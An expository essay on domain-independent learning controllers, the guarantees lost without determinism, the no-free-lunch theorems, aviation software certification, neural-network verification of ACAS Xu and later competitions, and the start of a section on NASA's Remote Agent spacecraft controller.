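# Domain-Independent Learning Controllers: How Much Task-Specific Engineering They Avoid and What They Cost in Guarantees

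## The claim, and what domain independence and determinism mean

A controller is the part of a system that chooses its actions based on what it senses and the goals people have given it. Engineers normally build a controller for one domain, meaning one kind of environment and its tasks, such as air traffic or kitchen work. A domain-independent learning controller is not designed for a particular domain. It starts with little knowledge of any particular task and learns what it needs, often while already in operation. The practical reason to build one is that engineers can't write rules in advance for everything a robot or a power grid will encounter over years of service, because they can't foresee it all.

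Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) made this aim an engineering requirement in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*. The report describes AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, a design for controllers of machinery such as robots, cars and power grids. The third of its nine requirements is that the system be independent of domain and task. The same requirement restricts AERA to "only missions for which rigorous determinism is not a requirement", where a mission is the set of goals and constraints that designers give a system. AERA needs this restriction because a system that meets the same situation again, with the same goals, will probably act differently, since it may have learned something in between.

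This trade-off raises two questions. The first is whether task-specific engineering disappears or only moves elsewhere. Task-specific engineering here means anything people make for one domain, including rules, models, rewards, interfaces, training data and control code. Nivel and colleagues do not claim to have eliminated it. Their system starts from a seed, the initial goals and models that programmers write, and it uses purpose-built devices to interact with the world, for jobs like machine vision and speech recognition. They argue that a purpose-built solution is always more efficient than a general one when engineers can define the job and its environment well. The second question is which guarantees are lost without determinism. "Determinism" can refer to several different properties, and a controller can lack one of them and keep the others.

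### Three grades of domain independence

Calling a controller domain-independent means that it can be used in a new domain unchanged, but the term is not very informative until one knows which part of the controller stays the same.

The least ambitious version of domain independence is a general engine that reads a hand-written domain model. One example is a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Someone writes down the available actions, what must be true before each one, and what becomes true after it. The same planner code can route parcels through a warehouse with one such description and schedule a telescope with another. Only the engine is domain-independent, since a person who knows warehouses had to write the warehouse model, and mistakes in that model become mistakes in the plans.

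A general learning algorithm replaces the written model with training. It keeps the same code and settings but starts from scratch in every domain, so it can learn to play chess in one and to make a robot walk in another, with no knowledge shared between the two. People still supply the labelled examples it learns from, or a simulator to practise in and a reward, which is a number that scores success. Writing a reward that captures what one wants is also engineering, even if it takes only a few lines.

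The most ambitious claim is that a trained system can work in a new domain with no further training. For example, a robot might clear the table in a house it has never entered. The work for the new house may then shrink to a sentence of instruction. It is less clear whether the total work shrinks, because someone had to collect the training data, and if the new house resembles the houses in those data, much of the engineering for it was done earlier.

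AERA fits none of these descriptions neatly. The core program that executes its models stays fixed, as in a general engine, but the system learns most of the models itself. It is still useful to distinguish the grades because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. For example, if an algorithm learns a hundred games from scratch, we still don't know whether any of the resulting players could manage a new game.

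### Repeatability, predictability and verifiability

Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, argues that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that whether a model is deterministic depends on how one defines its inputs and behaviour. For example, a program that draws random numbers seems to give different results from run to run, but its generator computes those numbers from a starting value. Wolpert and Macready (1997) remark in a footnote to *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that such generators are deterministic once that value is fixed. The same program, running on the same machine, is therefore deterministic only when the starting value counts as one of its inputs.

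Narrower terms avoid the trouble. A system is repeatable if the same input and internal state always give the same output. It is predictable if people can say in advance what it will do in a situation. It is verifiable if someone can show that a stated property holds in every case covered, not only in the cases they tested.

A neural network with fixed weights is repeatable because it performs the same arithmetic each time, so the same photograph gives the same answer. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, notes in its glossary that people sometimes use "deterministic" to distinguish conventional software from machine learning, although a frozen model on suitable hardware may also be deterministic. But nobody can tell from a network's millions of weights how it will answer a new photograph. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, defines predictability in its 2024 guidance on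 machine learning as the degree to which a system's state can be correctly forecast in quantitative terms, and lists excessive complexity as one of its limits. The guidance also describes attacks in which a small change to the input produces a large change in the output. For example, images projected onto a runway could cause a landing aid to warn the pilot of an object there. A frozen network will make that mistake every time it gets the same input, which helps an engineer reproduce the fault but doesn't help a pilot anticipate it.

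A randomised sorting program is the opposite case. Quicksort picks one item of a list at random, compares all the others with it, puts the smaller ones on its left and the larger ones on its right, and then treats each side the same way. On the list 3, 1, 2 it needs two comparisons if it picks the 2, since each side then holds a single item, and three if it picks the 1 or the 3. The number of steps varies unpredictably, but the result is provably the same every time. After each round the chosen item is in its final place and each side is shorter than the list it came from, so the process must end with everything in order. The randomness does no harm in a mission that only needs a correctly sorted list, but it is a problem in one that needs the answer after exactly the same delay every time.

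A controller that keeps learning is harder to classify. Suppose a delivery robot finds a corridor blocked on Monday, waits, and loses ten minutes. On Thursday it finds the same corridor blocked and turns round at once. The robot looks inconsistent to someone who sees only the corridor, but it may still be repeatable, because its internal state differs on the two days. If Monday's memory were restored and Monday's sensor readings replayed, a repeatable robot would wait again. When Nivel and colleagues call their systems "essentially non-deterministic", they mean much the same thing, that behaviour depends on accumulated experience.

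So a controller that learns can still be repeatable, but it is harder to predict, because a forecast now needs the system's whole history as well as the present situation. It may also be harder to verify, because a proof about the controller may no longer hold once it has learned more. A proof survives only if it holds whatever the system learns, or if it concerns a part that learning cannot alter. Nivel and colleagues keep one such part, the management of the system's motivations, out of reach of its self-rewriting. They expect the rest of the system to reach its goals within its constraints consistently and reliably, even though it never repeats a known algorithm internally. The quicksort proof establishes this kind of consistency, but Nivel and colleagues only expect it. Their expectation is weaker than what standard real-time control offers, which is a proof before operation that every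 job will get its turn.

Testing is a poor substitute for proof when a controller has many possible inputs. A controller that reads ten sensors, each with a thousand possible values, can meet 10^30 different inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about thirty trillion years. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (DEEL Certification Workgroup, 2021) notes that testing generally reaches only an infinitesimal part of a typical learned system's input space. It turns to formal methods, which prove a property for all inputs at once. Such proofs exist for some neural networks of moderate size, including ones that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, but the method covers only properties that can be written as linear combinations of variables.

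It is therefore possible in principle to prove that a learned controller meets a specification. One obstacle is the controller's size, and another is that somebody must first write the specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. This is feasible for keeping two aircraft apart, but it is hard to know how to start writing one for cleaning up a playroom, which Nivel and colleagues give as a task that five-year-olds could do and the machines of 2013 could not.

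Certification practice reflects the difference between these properties. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) interprets the functional safety standards, the rules for developing safety-related electronics and software, as disallowing or strongly discouraging both probabilistic behaviour and learning that reconfigures the system. EASA distinguishes offline learning, where developers freeze the model at the end of development, from online learning, where the model's parameters keep changing in operation. Freezing the model makes its behaviour repeatable, but EASA does not consider that sufficient. In its 2024 guidance, the agency said it would initially accept no learned components at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft equipment, because there was not yet an agreed way to show compliance with some of the harder objectives.

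According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 to prepare for systems that assist people or collaborate with them. Nivel and colleagues describe their controller as one that no operator can command directly. Such a controller would fall under a further level, advanced automation, which the agency had deferred to later guidance.

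### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out domain-independent learning. Roughly, they state that every algorithm does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. David Wolpert published the first of these theorems, for learning from examples, in the 1990s, and he and William Macready then proved similar ones for search.

For example, suppose there are three possible inputs, a, b and c, and each has a label, 0 or 1. If we write the labels in that order, there are eight functions that could assign them: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. Once a learner has seen the labels 0 for a and 1 for b, only 010 and 011 remain, and they give c different labels. The same happens whatever the first two labels are, so if all eight functions are equally likely, any guess about c is right half the time. A learner that always copies the label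 of b is right on 000, 011, 100 and 111, and one that always does the reverse is right on the other four.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a version in which the learner gets feedback as it goes. On each of three mornings it predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, and then finds out. There are eight possible histories and 2^7 = 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule is right all three times in exactly one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three, and wrong every time in one. This is because, for any given rule, each pattern of hits and misses, such as hit, miss, hit, is produced by exactly one history.

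In search, the task is to find a good point by trying points one after another. Wolpert and Macready proved that the average performance of any two search algorithms is identical across all possible problems, so that a program that always steps downhill is as good at finding summits, on average, as one that steps uphill. What decides performance on a given range of problems is the match between the problems and the algorithm. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes this match as an inner product of two vectors, which amounts to

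P(φ) = Σ_f P(φ | f, A) · P(f)

where f runs over all possible problems, A is the algorithm and φ is its score. The first factor describes how the algorithm fares on each problem and contains nothing about the world. The second is the probability that the world poses each problem, and it contains nothing about the algorithm. Make P(f) the same for every f, and the choice of A stops mattering.

That equal weighting is contested. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, point out that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because if all eight functions are equally likely, the labels of a and b carry no information about c. Wolpert treats the uniform distribution as a tool, not a description of the world, and objects that merely observing that the world is not uniform is not enough to choose an algorithm. Scientists usually choose the method that performs best on held-out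 data, but over all possible problems, choosing the worst performer would succeed just as often. Everyone prefers the usual practice, but he says no one has formalised the assumption that justifies it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden of proof lies with Wolpert, and that they see little reason to suppose that learning problems are drawn from any distribution at all.

Even without assuming a uniform distribution, in the standard settings any rule that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another rule does well. For example, the copying learner fails on 010, where its opposite succeeds. This result matters more for domain independence than the dispute over the uniform distribution. Every learner needs assumptions, called an inductive bias, so no controller can be independent of every domain that can be described mathematically.

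The assumptions a learner needs don't have to be specific to one task, though people often conclude that they do. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, using a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Very few strings are simple, since at most one in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. A data set drawn uniformly from all possible data sets will therefore almost always be patternless. But the real data sets that Goldblum and colleagues examined compress well, so a preference for simple explanations is an assumption that suits many domains.

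One experiment trained a small convolutional network, a design made for photographs, on tables of data about matters like click prediction and airline delays. Each row became an image with one pixel per feature, and the network learned to predict the row's label. The tables have none of the spatial structure that such a network exploits, but it still predicted well, and a mathematical bound on its error, based on simplicity, came close to the measured error.

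Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, make the same case in general terms. They argue that a preference for the simplest theory that fits, together with a broad assumption that environments have structure, is enough to prove that induction works. Wolpert objects that arguments of this type assume a distribution over problems instead of deriving one. That seems right, which is why the measurements on real data carry more weight here than the proof. The measurements support a fairly broad assumption about the world. AERA's designers similarly assume that the environment is not random and stays stable long enough for the system to encounter recurring states.

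It is unclear how far the bet carries over from labelling the rows of a table to control, where a controller's actions change what it senses next. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program could pick the best of 100 million candidate models using 20,000 held-back examples, and that with more than 99% probability the error on those examples would differ from the true error by less than 3.4 percentage points. This would automate a choice that specialists now make task by task, but someone would still have to collect and label the examples.

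Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard learning algorithms take both data and a model as input, where the model is a set of hypotheses someone has chosen for the application. The algorithm is generic, and the task-specific engineering goes into choosing the model, which introduces the bias. Theory can then guarantee only that the algorithm will do about as well as the chosen model allows. If the model suits the domain badly, the guarantee still holds but is of little use.

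### Three questions for any controller

A controller may thus be general in one part and tailored in another, and it may keep one guarantee while losing another. To judge a particular controller, it helps to ask which of the engine, the learning algorithm and the trained system stayed fixed when it moved between domains. It also helps to ask what people still had to make for the new domain, including the data and the rewards, which are easy to overlook because they are not code. The last question is what anyone could guarantee about its behaviour, and whether they knew this from a proof, from tests or from watching it work a few times.

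## Software built for one task: aircraft collision avoidance

Engineers who write software for an airliner define the task first. They know which sensors the program will read, how often it must produce an output and which outputs would be dangerous, and they use this knowledge to establish guarantees before the aircraft flies. Designers of domain-independent controllers hope to avoid most of that work. Collision avoidance is an example of what the work makes possible. Since the 1980s, engineers have built collision avoidance software from hand-written rules, then from computed tables, and then from neural networks, and some of the earlier guarantees have become harder to give.

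### Requirements, coverage and timing

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE published as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as a way to show that software is fit to fly. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* and a nearly identical text from the European regulator EASA describe the standard as a set of objectives, activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. How much a developer must do depends on what a failure could cause. Level A, the strictest, covers software whose failure could bring down the aircraft, while software with no effect on safety has no objectives to meet.

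Much of the work is tracing requirements. Suppose an alert must sound when another aircraft is less than 25 seconds away. Engineers break this requirement into more detailed ones, link each of those to the lines of code that implement it, and link the tests to the requirements. The code must also trace back to the requirements, so if a reviewer finds a line that no requirement explains, the developers must justify it or remove it.

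Developers must also show that their tests have exercised the code. At level A, the tests must show that every condition in every decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, a program might sound an alert if the position data are fresh and the other aircraft is either close or closing fast. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to meet the requirement. In the first test, the data are fresh and the aircraft is close but not closing fast, so the alert sounds. The second test changes only the data, from fresh to stale, and the alert stays silent. In the third, the data are fresh but the aircraft is neither close nor closing fast, so the alert is silent again. In the fourth, the aircraft is still distant but is now closing fast, and the alert sounds. These tests would expose many mistakes in the logic, but they don't prove that the program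 is right for every distance and speed.

Timing is a separate matter. DO-178C has reviewers examine the longest time the code can take to run, but several tasks usually share a processor, and a task that needs one millisecond may have to wait ten for the others. Liu and Layland, in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, showed in 1973 how to prove that every task will still finish on time. They considered tasks that recur at fixed intervals, each of which must finish before its next turn comes round. A more urgent task can interrupt a less urgent one, and the tasks with the shortest intervals rank as the most urgent. With n tasks, every deadline is then safe if

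C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ ≤ n(2^(1/n) − 1)

where C is a task's longest running time and T is its interval. The left side is the share of the processor's time that the tasks need.

Suppose one task needs 1 ms in every 4, another needs 1 ms in every 5, and a third needs 2 ms in every 10. Together they use 25% + 20% + 20% = 65% of the processor. This is below the bound for three tasks, which is 3(2^(1/3) − 1), or about 78%, so no task will ever miss a deadline. A task waits longest when all the more urgent tasks start at the same moment as it does, so one can confirm the result by hand from that case alone. If all three start at time zero, the first finishes at 1 ms, the second at 2 ms and the third at 4 ms, well before its deadline at 10 ms.

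The bound falls as tasks are added, from 83% for two tasks towards 69% for very many. Some sets of tasks exceed it and still meet every deadline. For example, tasks that need 1 ms in every 2, 1 in every 4 and 2 in every 8 use the whole processor and all finish on time. Other sets above the bound miss deadlines. If one task needs 2 ms in every 5 and another needs 4 in every 7, they use 97% of the processor, and the second task has done only 3 of its 4 ms when its deadline arrives. Liu and Layland showed that a scheduler can use all of the processor if it changes priorities as it runs, always choosing the task whose deadline is nearest. The second task would then finish on time.

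All these proofs need a complete list of tasks and a maximum running time for each. Engineers can supply both when they have written every task themselves, but a controller that creates new tasks as it learns has no such list. AERA's designers also reject fixed schedules.

### Reusing a design within one domain

Much of this engineering repeats from one aircraft to the next. In the early 1990s several projects tried to reuse it through domain-specific software architectures. Developers would study a family of related programs, work out which parts they share and how those parts connect, and then assemble each new program from standard components. *Creating Reference Architectures* (Batory, 1995) describes ADAGE, an avionics project of this kind that used program generators to put components together according to a shared model. *Distributed Intelligent Control and Management (DICAM) Applications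 and Support for Semi-Automated Development* (Hayes-Roth, Erman and Terry) sets out a four-year effort to do the same for intelligent controllers. The goal was to greatly reduce the time developers needed to build real-time systems that control several coordinated machines.

With this approach, experts have to put their domain knowledge into the design only once, and a component that has flown on ten aircraft has a track record that a new one lacks. Because the designers know which components can appear and how they connect, they can also work out in advance how the parts will affect one another. A general controller has none of these advantages at first and must learn structure that an avionics engineer could have specified from the start.

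The drawback is that someone has to analyze the domain, which is worthwhile only if enough similar products follow. The analysis also limits what the finished system can handle, since a generator can only combine parts that the analysts thought of. The architecture stays fixed across one product family, and people still do the task-specific engineering, but they spread that work over more products. This approach doesn't help a robot that leaves the family's domain.

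### From written rules to computed tables

Aviation authorities require the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on all large commercial aircraft. TCAS II, the version that gives pilots instructions to manoeuvre, uses hand-written rules. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and estimates the time until they would meet by dividing the distance to each by the closing speed. Two jets six nautical miles apart, closing at 900 knots, would meet in 24 seconds. If the time falls below a threshold of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, and the aircraft will also pass too close vertically, the pilots hear an instruction to climb or descend. Aircraft that converge very slowly could get dangerously close before the time fell below the threshold, so engineers also added a minimum distance.

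Rules like these suit DO-178C because a reviewer can read each one and trace it to a requirement, but they are harder to improve. If engineers raise a threshold to prevent one kind of collision, pilots may get more false alarms, and it takes a lot of simulation to find out whether they will.

The newer family, ACAS X, replaces the written rules with an optimisation, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex*. Engineers model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, which describes the situations that can arise and how likely each is to follow from another, and allows for sensors that show the true situation imperfectly. They also set a penalty for each bad outcome, and a computer works out which advice has the lowest expected penalty. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 1 for an alert. If the risk of collision is one in a thousand without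 an alert and one in ten thousand with it, the expected penalty is 10 for staying silent and 1 + 1 = 2 for alerting, so the system should alert. If the risk without an alert is only one in a hundred thousand, the expected penalty for silence is 0.1, which is less than the penalty for the alert alone, so the system should stay silent.

People write the model of how aircraft move and choose the penalties for collisions and alerts, instead of writing the rules themselves. Both are specific to collision avoidance. This task-specific engineering may be easier to debate than the rules were, because treating one collision as being as bad as 10,000 alerts has a clearer meaning than setting a threshold at 25 seconds.

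ACAS Xu is the variant for unmanned aircraft, and it advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table of computed answers took up more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory for it. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. In the version that Katz and colleagues studied, 45 networks took up less than 3 MB. Because a network also gives answers between the table's grid points, it can sometimes do better than the table.

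The system has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. It uses 45 networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time and five kinds of previous advice, so each network takes only the other five inputs. Each network has 300 units across six hidden layers and gives five scores, for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

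These networks learned under unusually good conditions. The table supplied a right answer for every training example, so nobody had to label data or design a reward, and training ended before anyone relied on the result. Even so, only some of the old assurance methods work well for them. Timing is still easy to prove, because a network of this type does the same number of multiplications for every input. Code coverage is much less informative, because the program that runs a network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and compares with zero, and a handful of tests can exercise all of it. The behaviour depends on about 13,000 learned numbers in each network, none of which can be traced to a requirement. Katz and colleagues note that earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which isn't enough to rule out a fault between the tested points.

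### How to prove something about a network

A verifier is a program that checks a property by searching for an input that violates it. If no such input exists, the property holds.

Each hidden unit of an ACAS Xu network adds up its inputs with fixed weights and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The weighted sums are linear, and there are fast methods for deciding whether a set of linear conditions has a solution. ReLU is not linear, but it consists of two linear pieces. If the sum is at least zero, the unit is active and outputs the sum. If the sum is at most zero, the unit is inactive and outputs zero. Choosing one piece for every unit makes the whole network a single linear function for all the inputs that fit the choice.

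Take a tiny network with one input x and two units. One unit computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(−x), and the output y is their sum. To prove that y stays below 1.5 whenever x lies between −1 and 1, the verifier looks for an x in that range with y of at least 1.5. There are four cases:

- If only the ReLU(x) unit is active, x is at least 0 and y = x, so y is at most 1.
- If only the ReLU(−x) unit is active, x is at most 0 and y = −x, so y is again at most 1.
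- If both are active, x must be 0, and so must y.
- If neither is active, the same follows.

No case allows a y of 1.5, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. If the claim had been that y stays below 0.5, the search would have found a counterexample such as x = 0.7, which anyone could confirm by running the network on it.

With two units there are four cases, and every further unit doubles the number. The 300 units of an ACAS Xu network give 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90, too many for any computer to check one by one. Cleverer methods avoid most of them, but Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every instance. Their proof shows how to turn any logic puzzle of a standard kind into a network and a property to verify, so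 a method that verified all networks quickly would also solve all of these puzzles quickly.

In practice many units never need splitting. If x lies between 0.2 and 1 in the tiny network, the ReLU(x) unit must be active and the other must be inactive, so only one case remains. The Reluplex algorithm uses this by extending the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear conditions, so that a unit's output may temporarily not match its input. It finds values that satisfy the linear part, then repairs the mismatched units, and splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrows the range of other units' possible values. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about a tenth of the units, the rest no longer needed splitting.

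This specialisation made a large difference. The solvers were tested on eight simple problems about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit per problem. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. Two of the general-purpose solvers solved none, two solved two each, and another solved three.

### What the 2017 study proved

Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on only one. The table gives the total computing time for the checks that finished.

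| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays under a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
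| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | ran out of time | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear" or weak left | 1 | violated | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

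The 171 checks took about ten days of computing in total. Of these, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and five without an answer. The violation of property 8 was a real fault, because the network did not match the table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already shown signs of the problem, and the plan was to retrain the network.

The networks violated property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow. The requirement seems obvious, but the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, and when that advice was a turn, "clear of conflict" could get the worst score. The researchers later concluded that this was acceptable. The error was therefore in the specification, even though engineers had studied collision avoidance for decades. Proofs of this kind are useful only if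 people specify the right properties.

Property 3 covers an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the aircraft. The intruder's speed is at least 960 feet per second and the aircraft's is at least 980. At those speeds the two would cover the distance between them in under a second, so a turn of 3 degrees per second could hardly help. The proof shows that the network does not give an absurd answer in that situation, but it does not show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. That depends on a series of answers and on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with other work on ACAS X to address this larger question.

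The size of the region also affects how long a proof takes. Reluplex could not finish Property 7, which covered every direction and heading and almost every distance. In another experiment, the researchers tested whether small changes to an input could change a network's advice. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds when they allowed each of its scaled values to change by up to 0.01, and about four hours when they allowed changes of up to 0.1. They also tried to prove that small changes never matter much for any input, but succeeded only for small networks. That proof requires two copies of the network, and so twice as many units.

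### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. The researchers measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recomputed their equations from the starting values if it exceeded a millionth. They say this increases confidence in the result but does not guarantee that it is correct.

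A more troublesome gap lies between the network in the proof and the software on the aircraft. Most verifiers treat a network as a function on the real numbers, but the program that runs it rounds after every operation. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two programs that run the same network but add the numbers in a different order can therefore give slightly different results. If a proof shows that one advisory always scores better than another, but by only a billionth, rounding may reverse their order and make the proven property false of the software.

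This problem has affected the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, in which teams run their verifiers on a common set of networks and properties. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and the judges might have to accept both answers. The 2026 rules count a counterexample against a rival's proof only if it satisfies the original conditions exactly when the judges run the network on their own fixed software. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still come out differently on other software. Engineers can reduce the risk by proving a property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error, or by using a verifier that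 accounts for rounding, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### Network verification in 2026

The ACAS Xu networks, which took Reluplex ten days, are now one of the competition's easier tests. The competition's version has 186 cases because it checks the first four properties on all 45 networks. In 2026, three tools solved all 186, including property 7, within a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in 47. PyRAT solved dozens of cases in under three seconds each.

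The best tools divide the problem into cases only when necessary. They first pass a whole range of inputs through the network at once and compute limits on the outputs. If the limits are tight enough, they prove the property. Otherwise, the tool splits the range or a unit in two and tries again, processing thousands of these pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. Without splitting, a deliberately simple entry that only computed limits and searched for counterexamples proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

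*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular sets of problems in 2025. The competition grew to eleven teams and 24 sets in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular cases. Vibecheck came second. Researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

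Tools can now prove properties of very large networks. The winner proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million learned numbers, though some of these properties concerned changes to only a single pixel. Properties that cover wider ranges of inputs are harder to prove. On a set of 60 image problems that its designer chose to be difficult, the best tool solved 63%. These networks had been specially trained to make proofs easier, which made them somewhat less accurate. One of them labelled 84% of its test pictures correctly, but its designer could prove for only 66% that the label would stay correct after a tiny change to the pixels.

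The properties proved for image classifiers are also much weaker. Nobody can specify, pixel by pixel, which pictures show a frog, so researchers take particular pictures and prove that the label stays the same for others very close to them. This gives no guarantee for a new picture. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of flight conditions. People could write them because each of the five inputs is a distance, an angle or a speed, and the right advice is known. A learned controller can therefore be verified if it has few inputs and someone can say precisely what it must do.

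Other control problems in the competition support this. In one set, the verifier must show that a quantity resembling energy keeps falling in a small simulated drone, so that the controller brings the drone back to a steady state. The system has six inputs, and two tools solved all 80 cases. In another set, with two to six inputs, the verifier must determine whether a system that starts in a safe region will always stay there. Three tools solved all 12 cases, finding violations in half of them. These properties cover more of the behaviour over time than the ACAS Xu ones do, but they depend on a model of the machine. The drone's model is itself a small network trained to imitate the physics, so the proof covers the real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

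The verifier itself can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and some strong tools still incur the penalty. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one and Vibecheck gave none. False proofs are hard to catch when no other tool can find a counterexample. On one set of 200 image problems, a tool that finished tenth overall reported a proof for every case, while the winner reported 123. The set's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may fail to expose faulty verifiers. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the tool.

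### The rules for learned software in aviation

Regulation still lags behind these methods. The FAA's circular on DO-178C, issued in July 2017 and still listed as active, predates the main effort to write a standard for learned software. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee for that purpose in 2019. Its first product was a statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the statement concluded that existing standards were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry would need new ways to show compliance.

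The committee published a classification of AI techniques in December 2024. The standard itself, to be numbered ED-324 and ARP6983, has taken longer. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. As described earlier, EASA does not yet accept learned components at the two highest assurance levels.

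A frozen ACAS Xu network is repeatable, but it lacks the chain from requirement to code on which DO-178C depends. EUROCAE's page is slightly misleading when it justifies the new standard by describing AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes the difference better, by contrasting functions inferred from data with functions that engineers code from requirements.

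They also say the industry wants machine learning for jobs that conventional engineering cannot readily do or does less efficiently, including flight-path prediction and seeing in poor visibility. Seeing in poor visibility has little in common with ACAS Xu, because the input is a camera image with many thousands of values and no table gives the right answer for each image.

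## General engines with a hand-written model: the Remote Agent spacecraft controller

Collision avoidance is a single job with a few inputs, but a spacecraft has many jobs to do at once, often out of contact with Earth. NASA usually has a large ground crew write detailed lists of timed commands. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) puts the crew for a mission like Cassini, the Saturn probe, at 100 to 300 people. For parts of one week in May 1999, a program called Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1, a probe that NASA had launched to test new technology. Operators gave the program goals instead of commands, and it worked out the commands itself.

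Remote Agent did not learn. It was a general engine that read a hand-written domain model, which is the least ambitious grade of domain independence. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that the controller's reasoning algorithms stay the same across missions, while people write new models for each one and may also have to write new advice on how to search.

### Three engines and their models

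The planner decides what the spacecraft should do over the next day or more. Its plan is a set of parallel timelines, one for each thing it tracks, such as where the spacecraft is pointing or what the camera is doing. The domain model lists what can appear on each timeline and what must go with it. For example, the ion engine may thrust only between two periods of standby, only while the spacecraft points in a constant direction, and only if 2,416 watts are available. The planning procedure is general and would work just as well for a factory. It starts with the goals, adds something the model requires that the plan still lacks, and repeats. If it runs into a contradiction, it returns to its latest choice and tries another.

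Searching this way can take far too long, so engineers also wrote heuristics, which are rules about what to try first. Muscettola and colleagues deliberately kept these rules separate from the model, which lets a spacecraft engineer check the model's facts about the machine without knowing how the search works. Most practical planners of the time used hierarchical task networks, which are hand-written recipes for breaking a job into steps. These recipes mix facts about the machine with advice about planning.

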